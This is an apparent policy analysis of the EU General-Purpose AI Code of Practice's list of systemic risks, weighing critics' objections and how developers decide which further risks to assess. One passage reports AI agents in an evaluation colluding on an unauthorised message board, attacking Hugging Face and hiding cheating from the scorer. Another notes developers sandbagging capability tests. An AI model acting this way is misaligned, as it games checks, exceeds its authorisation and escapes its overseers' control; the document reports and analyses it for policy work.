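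The chairs' answer was the Model Report, which gives the AI Office a chance to challenge an omission. This is better than nothing, but the Office would have to notice the omission and be willing to press a company that had signed voluntarily. Outsiders could do little to help, because the third draft required developers to publish such documents only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

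CDT's own evidence also suggests that a required list would not have been enough. It cited an early analysis of the risk reports that platforms must publish under the Digital Services Act. The analysis found that platforms had concentrated on risks from their users' behaviour and paid less attention to risks from the design of their services, including their algorithms. They were selective even though the law required them to consider fundamental rights. If the Code had required developers to assess discrimination, they might have been similarly selective, but the AI Office would at least have had an assessment to criticise.

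I think the groups were right that an optional list creates a weak incentive. But they ignored the Model Report and the remaining duty to consider foreseeable risks when they claimed that the third draft removed "all incentives" to consider fundamental rights.

### What the groups won and how they judged it

Benifei had met the AI Office's experts on the day the lawmakers sent their letter, and afterwards thought there was "space for improvement". He also suspected that the Commission was responding to pressure from the Trump administration, and said concessions "would never be enough" to satisfy it. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, told Meyer that the drafters looked forward to further discussions with everyone involved.

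The final text moved some way towards the critics. Its examples, which cover all the harms the groups had raised, are worded more firmly, and its definition of harmful manipulation is broader. These changes came after the letters, but the chairs did not explain them, so it is unclear how much the campaign contributed.

The groups failed to win their main demand, which was to make discrimination, privacy violations, sexual abuse material, intimate images and threats to democracy required risks of their own. As early as the first draft, CAIDP had asked for "fundamental rights violations at scale" to be an explicit systemic risk, but the final list has no such entry.

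Some of the critics still welcomed the result. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that Benifei and Michael McNamara, who chair the Parliament's working group on implementing the Act, said the Code balanced industry's concerns with civil society's demands, including on fundamental rights. They acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had put considerable pressure on the drafting, and called on all providers to sign the whole Code.

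Benifei had signed the March letter, so this was a marked change of tone. He may have been satisfied by the final changes, or he may have decided that an imperfect Code with many signatories was better than a stronger one that the companies refused to sign. The statements from CDT, BEUC, CAIDP and the signatories of the joint letter discussed above all date from before July 2025, so they show what those groups thought of the drafts, not of the final list.

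Hacker and colleagues, who did assess the final version, were more critical than the MEPs. They describe a "fundamental rights gap" and doubt that the examples will lead providers or the AI Office to pay much attention to discrimination or false information, because the Code focuses so clearly on its four named risks. They propose changing the Act to separate the question of which risks are systemic from the question of which developers must deal with them. Lawmakers could then recognise that ordinary models can cause systemic harm and still limit the heaviest duties to a few large companies. The chairs could not have made that change, because they had to work with the Act's definition.

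## The case that the list names unproven risks or asks too much of developers

The campaigners mainly objected to what the chairs had left out of the list, while other critics objected to risks that were on it or to the work it created for developers. Some of these critics build or study open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) so that anyone can run and change them. The large technology companies and their trade associations also complained.

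### Hugging Face's objections to the named risks

Hugging Face, a company that runs a large platform for sharing AI models, published its comments on the first draft on 12 December 2024 in *EU AI Act* (2024). It thought the list gave too much space to "remote and speculative risks", and it criticised four of the six entries:

- **CBRN risks.** Recent research showed that these were still a remote concern.
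- **Persuasion and manipulation.** These depend too much on context for a developer to evaluate or reduce them in the model itself.
- **Loss of control.** This was a "speculative notion" without a clear definition or an account of how the harm would happen.
- **Automated AI research.** This was not a risk or even a hazard, and at most made other risks worse.

The company found cyber offence and large-scale discrimination more realistic, but questioned how a developer could measure either from the model alone. CDT had made a related complaint that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to fundamental rights for which evidence already existed.

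A week later, in the second draft, the chairs made the same point about capabilities in general and dropped automated AI research as a separate risk. It is unclear whether Hugging Face's comments influenced them.

Hugging Face thought the main danger was unintended harm from companies using immature AI products on a huge scale. Its examples included faulty AI-generated code causing a worldwide computer outage, like the one that followed the failure at the security company CrowdStrike, and several public services relying on AI that repeatedly fails the same group of people. The company argued that such harms come from high-impact capabilities, because developers market their models as able to write secure software or decide who should receive benefits. But the Act's test is what a model can do, and a weak model with exaggerated marketing could cause the same harm.

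Hugging Face proposed replacing the list with three categories: careless use of AI in critical settings, threats to information security that grow with scale, and abuse that AI makes much easier to carry out in bulk. Independent researchers would study these risks, perhaps under the AI Office's scientific panel, while developers supplied information and applied the findings to their own models. This could have produced better evidence than each company testing its own model in private. But Article 55 makes the provider responsible for assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so the Code could not have assigned most of that work to outside researchers.

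Hugging Face returned to the subject in *EU AI Act* (2025), published two days after the third draft. By then the required list had its final four risks. Hugging Face called cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of them and objected to the other three. On CBRN risks, it quoted a study that found current language models and biological AI tools "do not pose an immediate risk". On manipulation, it saw no convincing evidence that better models play a major role in problems such as misinformation on online platforms. It described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard.

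It asked the chairs to at least move these three risks to the additional list until the next review, which it expected in two years. Large developers could then continue researching them, but nobody would have to assess them. The chairs kept all three on the required list.

The Act's definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable effects, so a risk can be systemic before any model has caused the harm, which supports the chairs' position. The biological study that Hugging Face quoted also called for better ways to understand how future models could increase the danger, which is a reason to keep testing. The company's objection about proof is harder to answer, because a developer cannot easily show that it has done enough if scientists do not agree on how to measure a risk.

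### The cost to small and open developers

Hugging Face argued that this lack of agreement would affect some developers much more than others. Researchers can test specific scenarios for cyber offence, and in the company's experience, collaboration makes such tests affordable for small developers. Without an accepted method, a small team has no shared tests to rely on, while a wealthy developer that publishes little about its work can still present results "somewhat thematically related" to the risk as an assessment.

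The company also suspected that the categories came from the safety frameworks of a few large developers. It understood why the chairs, who needed these developers to sign, might choose risks they were already willing to discuss. But the large developers had chosen and defined the categories with little outside scrutiny, and people with other concerns would find it harder to get attention. Civil society groups shared this suspicion but wanted a longer list.

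In the European Commission's third draft, 16 of the 18 commitments applied only to providers of models with systemic risk, and the chairs expected there to be few of them. Hugging Face was not reassured, because small teams were increasingly matching the best models by building on open ones. It also noted that the draft's "proportionate" requirements were mostly proportionate to the risk, with little allowance for the size of the developer. Bryson was harsher about the assumption that there would be few such companies, which sounded to her like someone trying to build a "moat" to keep competitors out.

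The burden on small developers is a good reason to help them with testing, but it does little to justify removing risks from the list. A model that helps someone make a weapon is just as dangerous if a ten-person team built it. Releasing a model's weights openly can increase the danger, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

Hugging Face's complaint about sharing is more persuasive. The company said the second draft had encouraged larger companies to share their evaluation results, while the third discouraged it. Sharing methods and results would have lowered small developers' costs without shortening the list.

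### What the companies wanted to change in the list

Several industry papers on the drafts are in the German parliament's public lobby register. In one, the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, headed "confidential", a group of unnamed model providers commented jointly on the second draft. They welcomed the narrower definition of manipulation, which no longer included misinformation, but wanted the chairs to remove large-scale discrimination from the list of systemic risks. They argued that discrimination was not specific to high-impact capabilities, and that developers could not easily measure it in a model because it depended heavily on how companies used the model.

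According to these providers, the chairs had themselves used the open questions on their feedback form to suggest removing discrimination from the list. If so, the chairs already had doubts about including it when they published the second draft, and the change in March was less sudden than it looked.

Once discrimination was off the required list, the same argument appeared against manipulation. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper, describes harmful manipulation in almost identical words as not specific to high-impact capabilities and "heavily influenced by system-level deployment decisions". It recommends moving manipulation to the lists of risks that developers need only consider. The argument was easy to apply to a second risk, though the two papers may come from different companies, so this does not prove that anyone changed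 position.

The same paper also argues that Article 5 of the Act already prohibits subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques in AI systems. But that ban is unlikely to deter a hostile influence campaign. Computer hacking and biological weapons are illegal too, yet none of the industry papers in the register proposes that the chairs drop cyber offence or CBRN risks. None of them objects to listing loss of control either, which fits Hugging Face's suspicion that the large developers were comfortable with most of the list.

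Companies also worried that the search for risks would have no clear limit. In their position paper, the providers considered the second draft's broader factors difficult to evaluate in a model and wanted them to be clearly voluntary. Another unsigned paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objects to evaluating a model for all existing and future uses relevant to a risk. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* includes a request to limit the taxonomy to risks that developers can effectively mitigate in the model.

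The companies wanted their responsibility to end at the model. Their concern is fair, because no developer can predict every product that someone will build on its model. The final text partly addresses it by asking signatories to consider only what they can reasonably foresee. Hugging Face also observed that many harms depend on context, but it wanted developers to look beyond the model, from the selection of training data to the products.

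One early industry request would have led to a longer list. In the September 2024 consultation, SIIA (2024), an American software trade association, recommended following international practice, including the Hiroshima code of conduct, when classifying risks. The campaigners later pointed out that this code covers bias and privacy.

### Objections to the rest of the Code

Most industry criticism was about other parts of the Code. The main complaint about safety duties concerned outside assessors. Recital 114 of the Act lets providers choose internal or external testing, and the providers' position paper called deep access for outside evaluators "a red line". CCIA Europe's *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), a technology trade association's statement on the second draft, accuses the drafters of reviving mandatory third-party assessment after the EU's legislators had explicitly rejected it. It makes the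 same accusation about treating smaller and larger developers differently, an approach close to what Hugging Face wanted.

CCIA Europe was still unhappy with the final version of the code. In *AI Act* (2025), it accepted that the safety measures were clearer but called them "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", giving external evaluations as its example. Fifteen European digital associations, including Germany's Bitkom and France's Numeum, had written more generally about heavy reporting duties in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025).

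The table separates these complaints by subject.

| Source | List of risks | Other safety duties | Copyright, disclosure or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* | Remove large-scale discrimination; make broader factors voluntary | Make external assessment optional; require fewer repeat evaluations | Remove several copyright measures; protect trade secrets |
| *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* | Stop requiring assessment of manipulation | Make external assessment optional; drop reports of "near-misses" | Require less detailed documentation; narrow the rules on copyright opt-outs |
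| CCIA Europe, on the second draft | No specific risk | Drop mandatory third-party assessment | Narrow the copyright measures; allow more time for comments |
| CCIA Europe, on the final Code | No specific risk | Make measures less prescriptive | Remove new copyright duties; allow more time to comply |
| *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* | No specific risk | Reduce requirements and reporting | Clarify the rules for companies that modify models |

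Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, also said nothing specific about the list when he announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports his claim that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said that it would hold back the development of advanced AI in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on it. In his full post, which UGGC Avocats (2025) reproduces, he mentions a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on implementation.

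Kaplan did not identify the measures he meant. Meta could have signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, as xAI did, so copyright alone probably does not explain its refusal to sign the full Code. But its statement is not evidence that any of the four risks was unproven.

The law firm Slaughter and May noted that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. After the final version came out, Brando Benifei told IAPP that providers had "obtained important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold the Code.

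### Loss of control after the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face had dismissed the research behind the loss-of-control category partly because commercial AI developers had done most of it and disclosed too little about the systems they tested. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out long tasks) attacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Ryan Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

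This makes it hard to dismiss the category as "science fiction". For several days, large numbers of agents did things their developer had not authorised, which fits the part of the Code's definition about people's ability to reliably direct a model. They also tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, although the investigators found they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents may only have been trying very hard to finish their task, but the definition does not require a hostile motive.

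The investigation does not show that people lost the ability to modify the models or shut them down, which the definition also covers. It examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". That description is reasonable, because the attack showed a danger but did not have the large-scale impact the Act requires.

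The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, which partly answers Hugging Face's complaint about research by commercial developers. But they relied on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI provided, almost all from a period that OpenAI had defined, and the company's systems remained compromised after that period ended. The report also contains no standard test for loss of control that other developers could use. Hugging Face's argument that the risk was implausible is therefore much weaker now, but its argument about measurement still partly holds.

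### Manipulation and the persuasion experiments

The evidence on manipulation has also changed since Hugging Face and the companies criticised the drafts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders. In three of its four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

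The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, and how much further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
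| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even after about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against it, they remained 4.1 points behind the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

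These results weaken the claim that developers cannot measure this kind of risk in a model. The researchers prompted several models to persuade people and compared the effects under controlled conditions, before anyone had built the models into a campaign. A developer could run a similar test, although few small teams could afford one with nearly 19,000 conversations.

But persuasion counts as harmful manipulation under the Code only if it involves a "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs. The researchers told the models to persuade people with information, and changing someone's mind with accurate facts is not a distortion. The more worrying result is that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

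The study also does not show that AI can manipulate a whole population. Participants were paid, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which a real campaign would struggle to achieve. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the average effect of AI on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Because the study tested private conversations, it does little to answer Hugging Face's doubt about whether better models make misinformation on platforms worse.

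The study does give some support to the companies' doubt that manipulation is specific to high-impact capabilities. The AI models wrote much longer replies than people did, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited the models to the length and speed of the coached debaters' messages, the models were no longer more persuasive than the debaters. Much weaker models can also write long replies quickly, so they might have part of the same advantage. The researchers did not test weak models, and Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive of those they did test, so capability may still matter. If the advantage comes mostly from speed and volume, a campaign could use a cheaper model whose developer has no duty under the Code to assess manipulation.

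## Whether the procedure for finding further risks makes up for a short list

Besides assessing the four specified risks, a signatory must look for any other systemic risks that its model poses. If this search works well, it matters much less that discrimination is not one of the four. But if a signatory can follow every step and still leave out risks it would rather not assess, then in practice it only has to assess the four.

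### The steps in Measure 2.1

Measure 2.1 of the Safety and Security Chapter contains the procedure, and the Chapter's first appendix supplies the detail. Both are in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The signatory goes through four steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", based on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
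2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. It uses that analysis to decide which of the risks are systemic.
4. It adds the four specified risks, whatever the analysis showed.

When it compiles the list, the signatory can't rely only on what its own staff already worry about. It must take into account:

- general information that doesn't depend on a particular model, for example from literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews, or surveys of vulnerable groups
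- information about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, which are situations that could have become serious incidents but did not
- relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel that advises it, or other bodies that the Office has endorsed for this purpose

The word "could" sets a low bar, and signatories must also draw on the long list of examples in Appendix 1.1, so a careful developer should start with many candidate risks. Most will drop out during the analysis.

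Appendix 1.2 lists three "essential" characteristics for the nature of a risk, which are the Act's conditions: specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant impact on the Union market, and spread across the value chain. It also lists six "contributing" characteristics. Two are whether the risk grows with a model's capabilities and whether it grows with the model's reach. The other four are the features of dangerous harms from the second draft, such as speed. The appendix gives no weights or scores, so each developer has to decide how much a contributing characteristic counts.

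The word "essential" suggests that a risk must have all three characteristics. But Gardhouse and colleagues note considerable uncertainty about the Act's definition, including whether a risk must meet all of its requirements. If a court decided that it need not, the appendix would be narrower than the law. Under the Chapter's glossary, the Act's definition prevails in such conflicts.

Appendix 1.3 lists 14 model capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors as sources of risk. Affordances are what a model's setup allows it to do, such as using tools. The capabilities include long-term planning and automating AI research. The propensities include discriminatory bias and "lawlessness", meaning that the model acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in its position would have. The other factors include the number of users and the level of human oversight.

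After identifying the systemic risks, the signatory must write scenarios under Measure 2.2 describing how each one might materialise. The scenarios must be "appropriate" in number and level of detail, and the signatory later bases its risk modelling on them. Because this step comes after the decision about which risks are systemic, the signatory never has to write a scenario for a risk it has rejected. That is unfortunate, because people often discover by working through a concrete scenario that a risk is more serious than they thought.

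### Discrimination in hiring and lending

In an example with invented figures, two developers, A and B, have similar frontier models. Each year, employers in the EU use each model to screen 20 million job applications, and banks use it to assess 5 million loan applications. One applicant in ten belongs to a particular ethnic minority. In paired tests, where two applications differ only in the applicant's name, each model turns down minority applicants one percentage point more often than others.

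For hiring, that makes 20 million × 0.1 × 0.01 = 20,000 extra rejections a year for each model. For loans, the same calculation gives 5,000.

Each developer's previous model had the same one-point gap. But it could only sort CVs, and employers used it for just 2 million applications, so it caused 2,000 extra rejections. The new model can run most of a recruitment process by itself. In lending, banks had already automated their decisions using simpler scoring software with a similar gap.

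Both developers put large-scale illegal discrimination on their first list, because Appendix 1.1 gives non-discrimination as an example. They identify the same sources of this risk: discriminatory bias, a large number of business users, and little human oversight. They disagree when they analyse the nature of the risk.

| Characteristic | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities (essential) | Yes, employers hand over whole decisions only because the model is so capable | No, older and weaker models have the same gap |
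| Significant impact on the Union market (essential) | Yes, thousands of people a year lose jobs or loans | Doubtful, extra rejections are 0.1% of all applications |
| Can spread at scale across the value chain (essential) | Yes, many products use the model | Yes |
| Grows with capabilities (contributing) | Yes, extra rejections in hiring rose tenfold | No, the harm per decision stayed the same |
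| Grows with reach (contributing) | Yes | Yes, and reach explains the whole increase |

Developer A therefore treats discrimination as a systemic risk, and Developer B does not. Neither has ignored any evidence.

#### Capability or reach

The main disagreement is about why employers use the new model for ten times as many applications. If they do so because it is cheaper or better marketed, the extra harm comes from reach, which is only a contributing characteristic and so can't make up for a missing essential one. If they do so because it can do work the old model could not, the extra harm comes from capability.

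The developers could investigate this by asking employers which tasks they would have given to the old model. If the answers show that 70% of the additional 18 million applications involve work the old model could not have done, then 12,600 of the 18,000 additional rejections result from greater capability, and Developer A has a good case. Measure 3.1 includes surveys among its suggested methods, but a developer doesn't have to carry out this one.

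Developer B could still reply that cheap models from other companies can now run a recruitment process too. A market analysis, another of the suggested methods, would show whether they can. If so, the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, and Developer B's answer is the better one.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that had learned from past hiring data to mark down CVs mentioning women's activities. That tool was far less capable than a modern frontier model, which gives some support to Developer B's position. Developer A's position gets some support from their warning that AI agents may intensify the problem, because an agent in charge of a whole recruitment process could have broad discretion over how to filter candidates and which tools to use to review them.

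#### How much harm is significant

The developers also disagree about what "significant" means, and the Code gives no figure. Karathanasis's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* criticises the Act's definition because unclear terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" can cause confusion about the source of a risk and the extent of its impact on the market.

Developer B's 0.1% is correct, but it divides the harm among everyone who applied. Among minority applicants, the figure is 1%. If many employers use the same model, it may also reject the same people repeatedly, which is worse for them than the same number of rejections spread over more people. Discrimination in hiring could then cause harm in lending, because someone who can't find a job is less likely to get a loan.

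Hacker and colleagues summarise the Act's test as whether a risk is significant "along some dimension", such as fundamental rights or public health. That test would suit Developer A better than the appendix, which requires a significant impact on the Union market. But a developer could meet the appendix's requirement by pointing to effects on employment and credit, which are economic, so this part of the disagreement is probably easier to settle than the part about capability.

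#### What each developer can cite

Developer A can cite Recital 110 (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), which lists "model fairness" among the factors that influence systemic risks. It can also cite the Chapter's recital on precaution, in which signatories recognise that they should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks. If use in hiring is growing quickly, Developer A can therefore count the harm it expects next year.

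An external study published by the Commission's research service, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, treats risks from model biases as systemic risks that become relevant when people use a model widely. This supports Developer A less than it seems to, because the study is about measuring reach to decide whether a *model* belongs in the systemic-risk group. A harm that becomes serious through wide use is also what Developer B means by a risk from reach.

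Developer B can cite the history of the list. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters explained the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights by saying that people can use general-purpose AI in many ways its developers don't directly know about, so companies further down the chain should be responsible.

The Act already regulates AI in hiring and lending as "high-risk", but that is not a reason for Developer B to drop a risk during the analysis, because the existence of other rules isn't one of the characteristics in Appendix 1.2. Those rules are also incomplete. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The fundamental rights assessment that the Act requires before deployment covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and systems for credit and insurance decisions, so a bank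 using AI for lending would have to carry one out, but an ordinary private employer using a hiring tool would not.

The better answer probably differs between the two uses. In hiring, the new model takes over decisions that employers would not have left to the old one, so Developer A's case is fairly strong until cheaper models catch up. In lending, simpler software had already caused the same harm, and Developer B is right that frontier capabilities add little. The procedure allows for this difference, since a developer can define the risk as discrimination in recruitment by AI agents and leave lending out. But a developer that prefers not to add a risk can also define it so broadly that the definition hides what is specific to frontier models.

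Privacy raises the same problem. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the duties on systemic risk cover privacy risks only to the extent that someone can show they meet the same three conditions. They also point out that the developer has to identify the harms that arise when others use its model, but usually can't see them.

### Concentration of power

Concentration of power, which the chairs added to the examples in the final text, passes the test that discrimination struggles with, because the risk comes mainly from very capable models. Only such a model could let a small group do the work of thousands of researchers, officials or soldiers. The effect on the market and on society could clearly be significant.

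The procedure is hard to apply when evidence is hard to get. Paired tests can measure bias in a day, but no comparable test shows whether a model will help a company or government gain too much power. That depends on who has access to the model, what competitors have, and how institutions respond. One careful developer could decide that the risk is too uncertain to call systemic, while another could cite the precautionary recital to include it.

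The developer also has a conflict of interest, because its own lead over competitors may be the source of the risk. It would have to describe a scenario in which it becomes too powerful and then decide whether that is acceptable. It has much less reason to hide a chemical weapons risk, since it gains nothing from an attack.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might handle such a risk. It is a template, based mainly on the Code and written from the point of view of an imaginary developer. The developer reviews concentration of power along with other risks, but the only risks it always selects are the four specified ones. It selects others according to whether they stem from its models' advanced capabilities, how much they could affect society, and characteristics such as speed. METR also notes that letting outside customers use a model's AI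 research abilities may help to address risks from concentration of power. Restricting access is the usual safeguard for a dangerous capability, so a developer that took concentration of power seriously might have to weigh it against another risk on its list.

### What changes when a developer identifies a risk

In the example, Developer A takes on a lot of work that Developer B avoids. For each identified risk, a signatory must:

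- write scenarios
- gather general information about the risk
- test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour
- model how the harm could happen
- estimate its probability and severity, in numbers or in words
- monitor the risk after release and give independent evaluators access to the model
- decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty

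Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If Developer A decides that the one-point gap is unacceptable, it has to reduce the gap or hold back the model. Developer B may still test for bias, but the Chapter does not make the model's release depend on the result.

Measure 4.1 sets stricter requirements for the four specified risks than for any others. For these, the signatory must set measurable risk tiers that are based on model capabilities and include at least one tier the model has not reached. For risks it has identified itself, the signatory may use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers are not suitable.

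Discrimination shows why the chairs allowed this. Tiers have to be based on capabilities, and a model does not become more discriminatory just by passing a capability threshold. Developer A might instead decide not to release a model with a gap of more than half a percentage point in paired tests in any major EU language. This limit is sensible and easier to check than many capability tiers.

But the exception makes the duty looser. The measure doesn't say that the other criteria must be measurable, so "no serious discriminatory effects" might be enough if the developer can justify it. The duty to forecast when a model will pass the next tier applies only to risks with tiers, so a developer that uses other criteria for discrimination doesn't have to make a forecast for it.

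Even for the specified risks, developers have a lot of control over which harms they assess in detail. In METR's template, the example tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks leaves out radiological weapons, because they would probably kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons, because the materials are so hard to get. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code.

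Leaving out a risk can also affect later models. The Code lets signatories skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed. For example, they don't have to send the AI Office a six-monthly report on a model if it meets this standard for each *identified* systemic risk. If Developer B's next model were more biased, that alone would not disqualify it from this exemption.

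### Whether anyone can make a developer add a risk

#### Who sees the reasoning

The main reader of the Model Report is the AI Office. In the report, a signatory must describe how it searched for systemic risks among the five types and justify its account of those it found. Measure 7.3 does not expressly require it to list the candidates it rejected or give reasons for each. Developer B could probably comply with the wording by describing its method in general terms and reporting on the four specified risks. METR's template is better here because the developer publishes its reasons for including or excluding risks, in the model cards that accompany its releases.

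The AI Office may also learn late how a developer searched for risks. A signatory normally has to provide the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, but one that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the developer decided to go ahead and describe any important changes in the risk landscape, but it can omit the section on how the developer identified the risks. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the Office sees that section.

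The Office can then ask for more under Measure 10.1, which requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and provide them on request. The decision to drop discrimination as a risk would probably count as one. But signatories may wait to compile this information until the Office asks, which makes it harder to tell the original reasons from later ones.

The public sees much less, because signatories have to publish at most a summary of the assessment results and the safeguards. A rights group could therefore read Developer B's summary without finding out whether the company had considered discrimination.

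#### What the AI Office can do

When compiling its list, a developer must take into account any information about a risk that the AI Office sends it or releases publicly. The Commission's enforcement announcement of August 2026, which added threats to fundamental rights to the four risks, is arguably such a release, since the Office is part of the Commission. But a developer can take information into account and still decide that a risk isn't systemic.

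The scientific panel can also raise risks under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, by sending the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". That phrase does not mention high-impact capabilities, so an alert about a biased hiring model seems possible even if experts disagree about whether the risk is specific to frontier models. The Commission can then investigate, but it would still have to decide whether the developer had broken any rule.

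Finally, the Commission can enforce Article 55, since signing the Code doesn't prove that a company has met its duty to assess systemic risks. If the Commission thought that Developer B had wrongly left out discrimination, it could rely on this article and ultimately impose a fine. But it would have to show that discrimination met the Act's definition of a systemic risk, and Developer B has a respectable argument that it doesn't.

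The uncertainty in the definition therefore protects the developer. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes the uncertainty about systemic risk part of the law, as "a flexible yet uncertain legal category", instead of resolving it. The *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, which the Institute for Law & AI helped launch in April 2026, is of limited help to a regulator looking for a firm answer, because it aims to set out the best arguments for each reading of a provision and not always to choose between them.

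The procedure can thus make a developer consider a risk and answer questions about leaving it out, but it can't make the developer add it. That is better than a closed list of four risks. A company that has never thought about discrimination would have to consider it, and the Office has a legal basis for asking about it. The procedure works best for risks that are clearly specific to the most capable models and that developers have overlooked. It does much less for a harm like discrimination, because a developer can defend leaving it out with a plausible reading of the law.

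#### What could change a developer's answer later

A developer has to make this decision more than once. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the Model Report at least every six months, based on a new assessment that starts with identifying the risks. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, so Developer B could keep its old reasoning if nothing relevant had changed.

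A serious incident would be a relevant change. If Developer B learned that its model had led to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, it would have to report this to the AI Office within 15 days, even though it had never listed discrimination as a systemic risk. It would also have to take the incident into account in its next search for risks. The incident would weaken its claim that the impact was insignificant, but it would not show that the harm was specific to frontier models.

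Information about ordinary use could help before any serious incident happens. The AI Office meets companies that have signed the Code in the Signatory Taskforce. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Office discussed how information on the real-world use and behaviour of models could support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. For Developer A and Developer B, the most useful information would be how employers use the models.

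### Guidance and changes to the list

More detailed guidance could narrow the gap between the two developers' answers. The law firm Paul, Weiss writes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the final Code has less detail on risk assessment frameworks than the earlier draft and relies more on general principles. The firm suggests that the Commission may hope for a consensus among companies, but sees "a lack of clarity" for now. Such a consensus would probably form around the risks companies already assess.

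The Commission has published several studies related to the problem. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose measuring high-impact capabilities by combining many benchmark results into one score. A statistical technique determines how much weight each benchmark gets, and the enforcement authority sets the threshold using a reference model. They recommend updating the method every six months and taking precautions against companies that deliberately underperform on the tests. This would help to show whether a model has high-impact capabilities, but not whether a particular harm is specific to those capabilities, which is what Developer A and Developer B disagree about.

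In a study of safety benchmarks, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend keeping the most rigorous and costly evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for use in high-risk areas. If hiring counts as such an area, the second condition would cover a hiring model without any argument about whether discrimination is specific to frontier models. But the recommendation is about testing and doesn't change the characteristics in the appendix. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues also want policymakers to encourage better safety benchmarks so that systemic risks are easier to identify.

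The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is the most detailed interpretation of any part of the Chapter, but it covers a different commitment, Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It interprets the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a checklist.

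One way to comply with Commitment 8 is to give the job of supporting and monitoring risk management, including risk assessments, to an executive who is not also in charge of research or products. This could indirectly help the search for further risks, because that executive has less reason to leave out a risk that might delay a release. But companies would also need a study of Measure 2.1 that explains, for example, how to tell whether an increase in harm comes from a model's capabilities or its reach.

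Taskforce meetings have covered related subjects. The third focused on forecasting and harmful manipulation, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. Both subjects are useful, but forecasts depend on the risks a developer has already identified, and manipulation is already on the required list.

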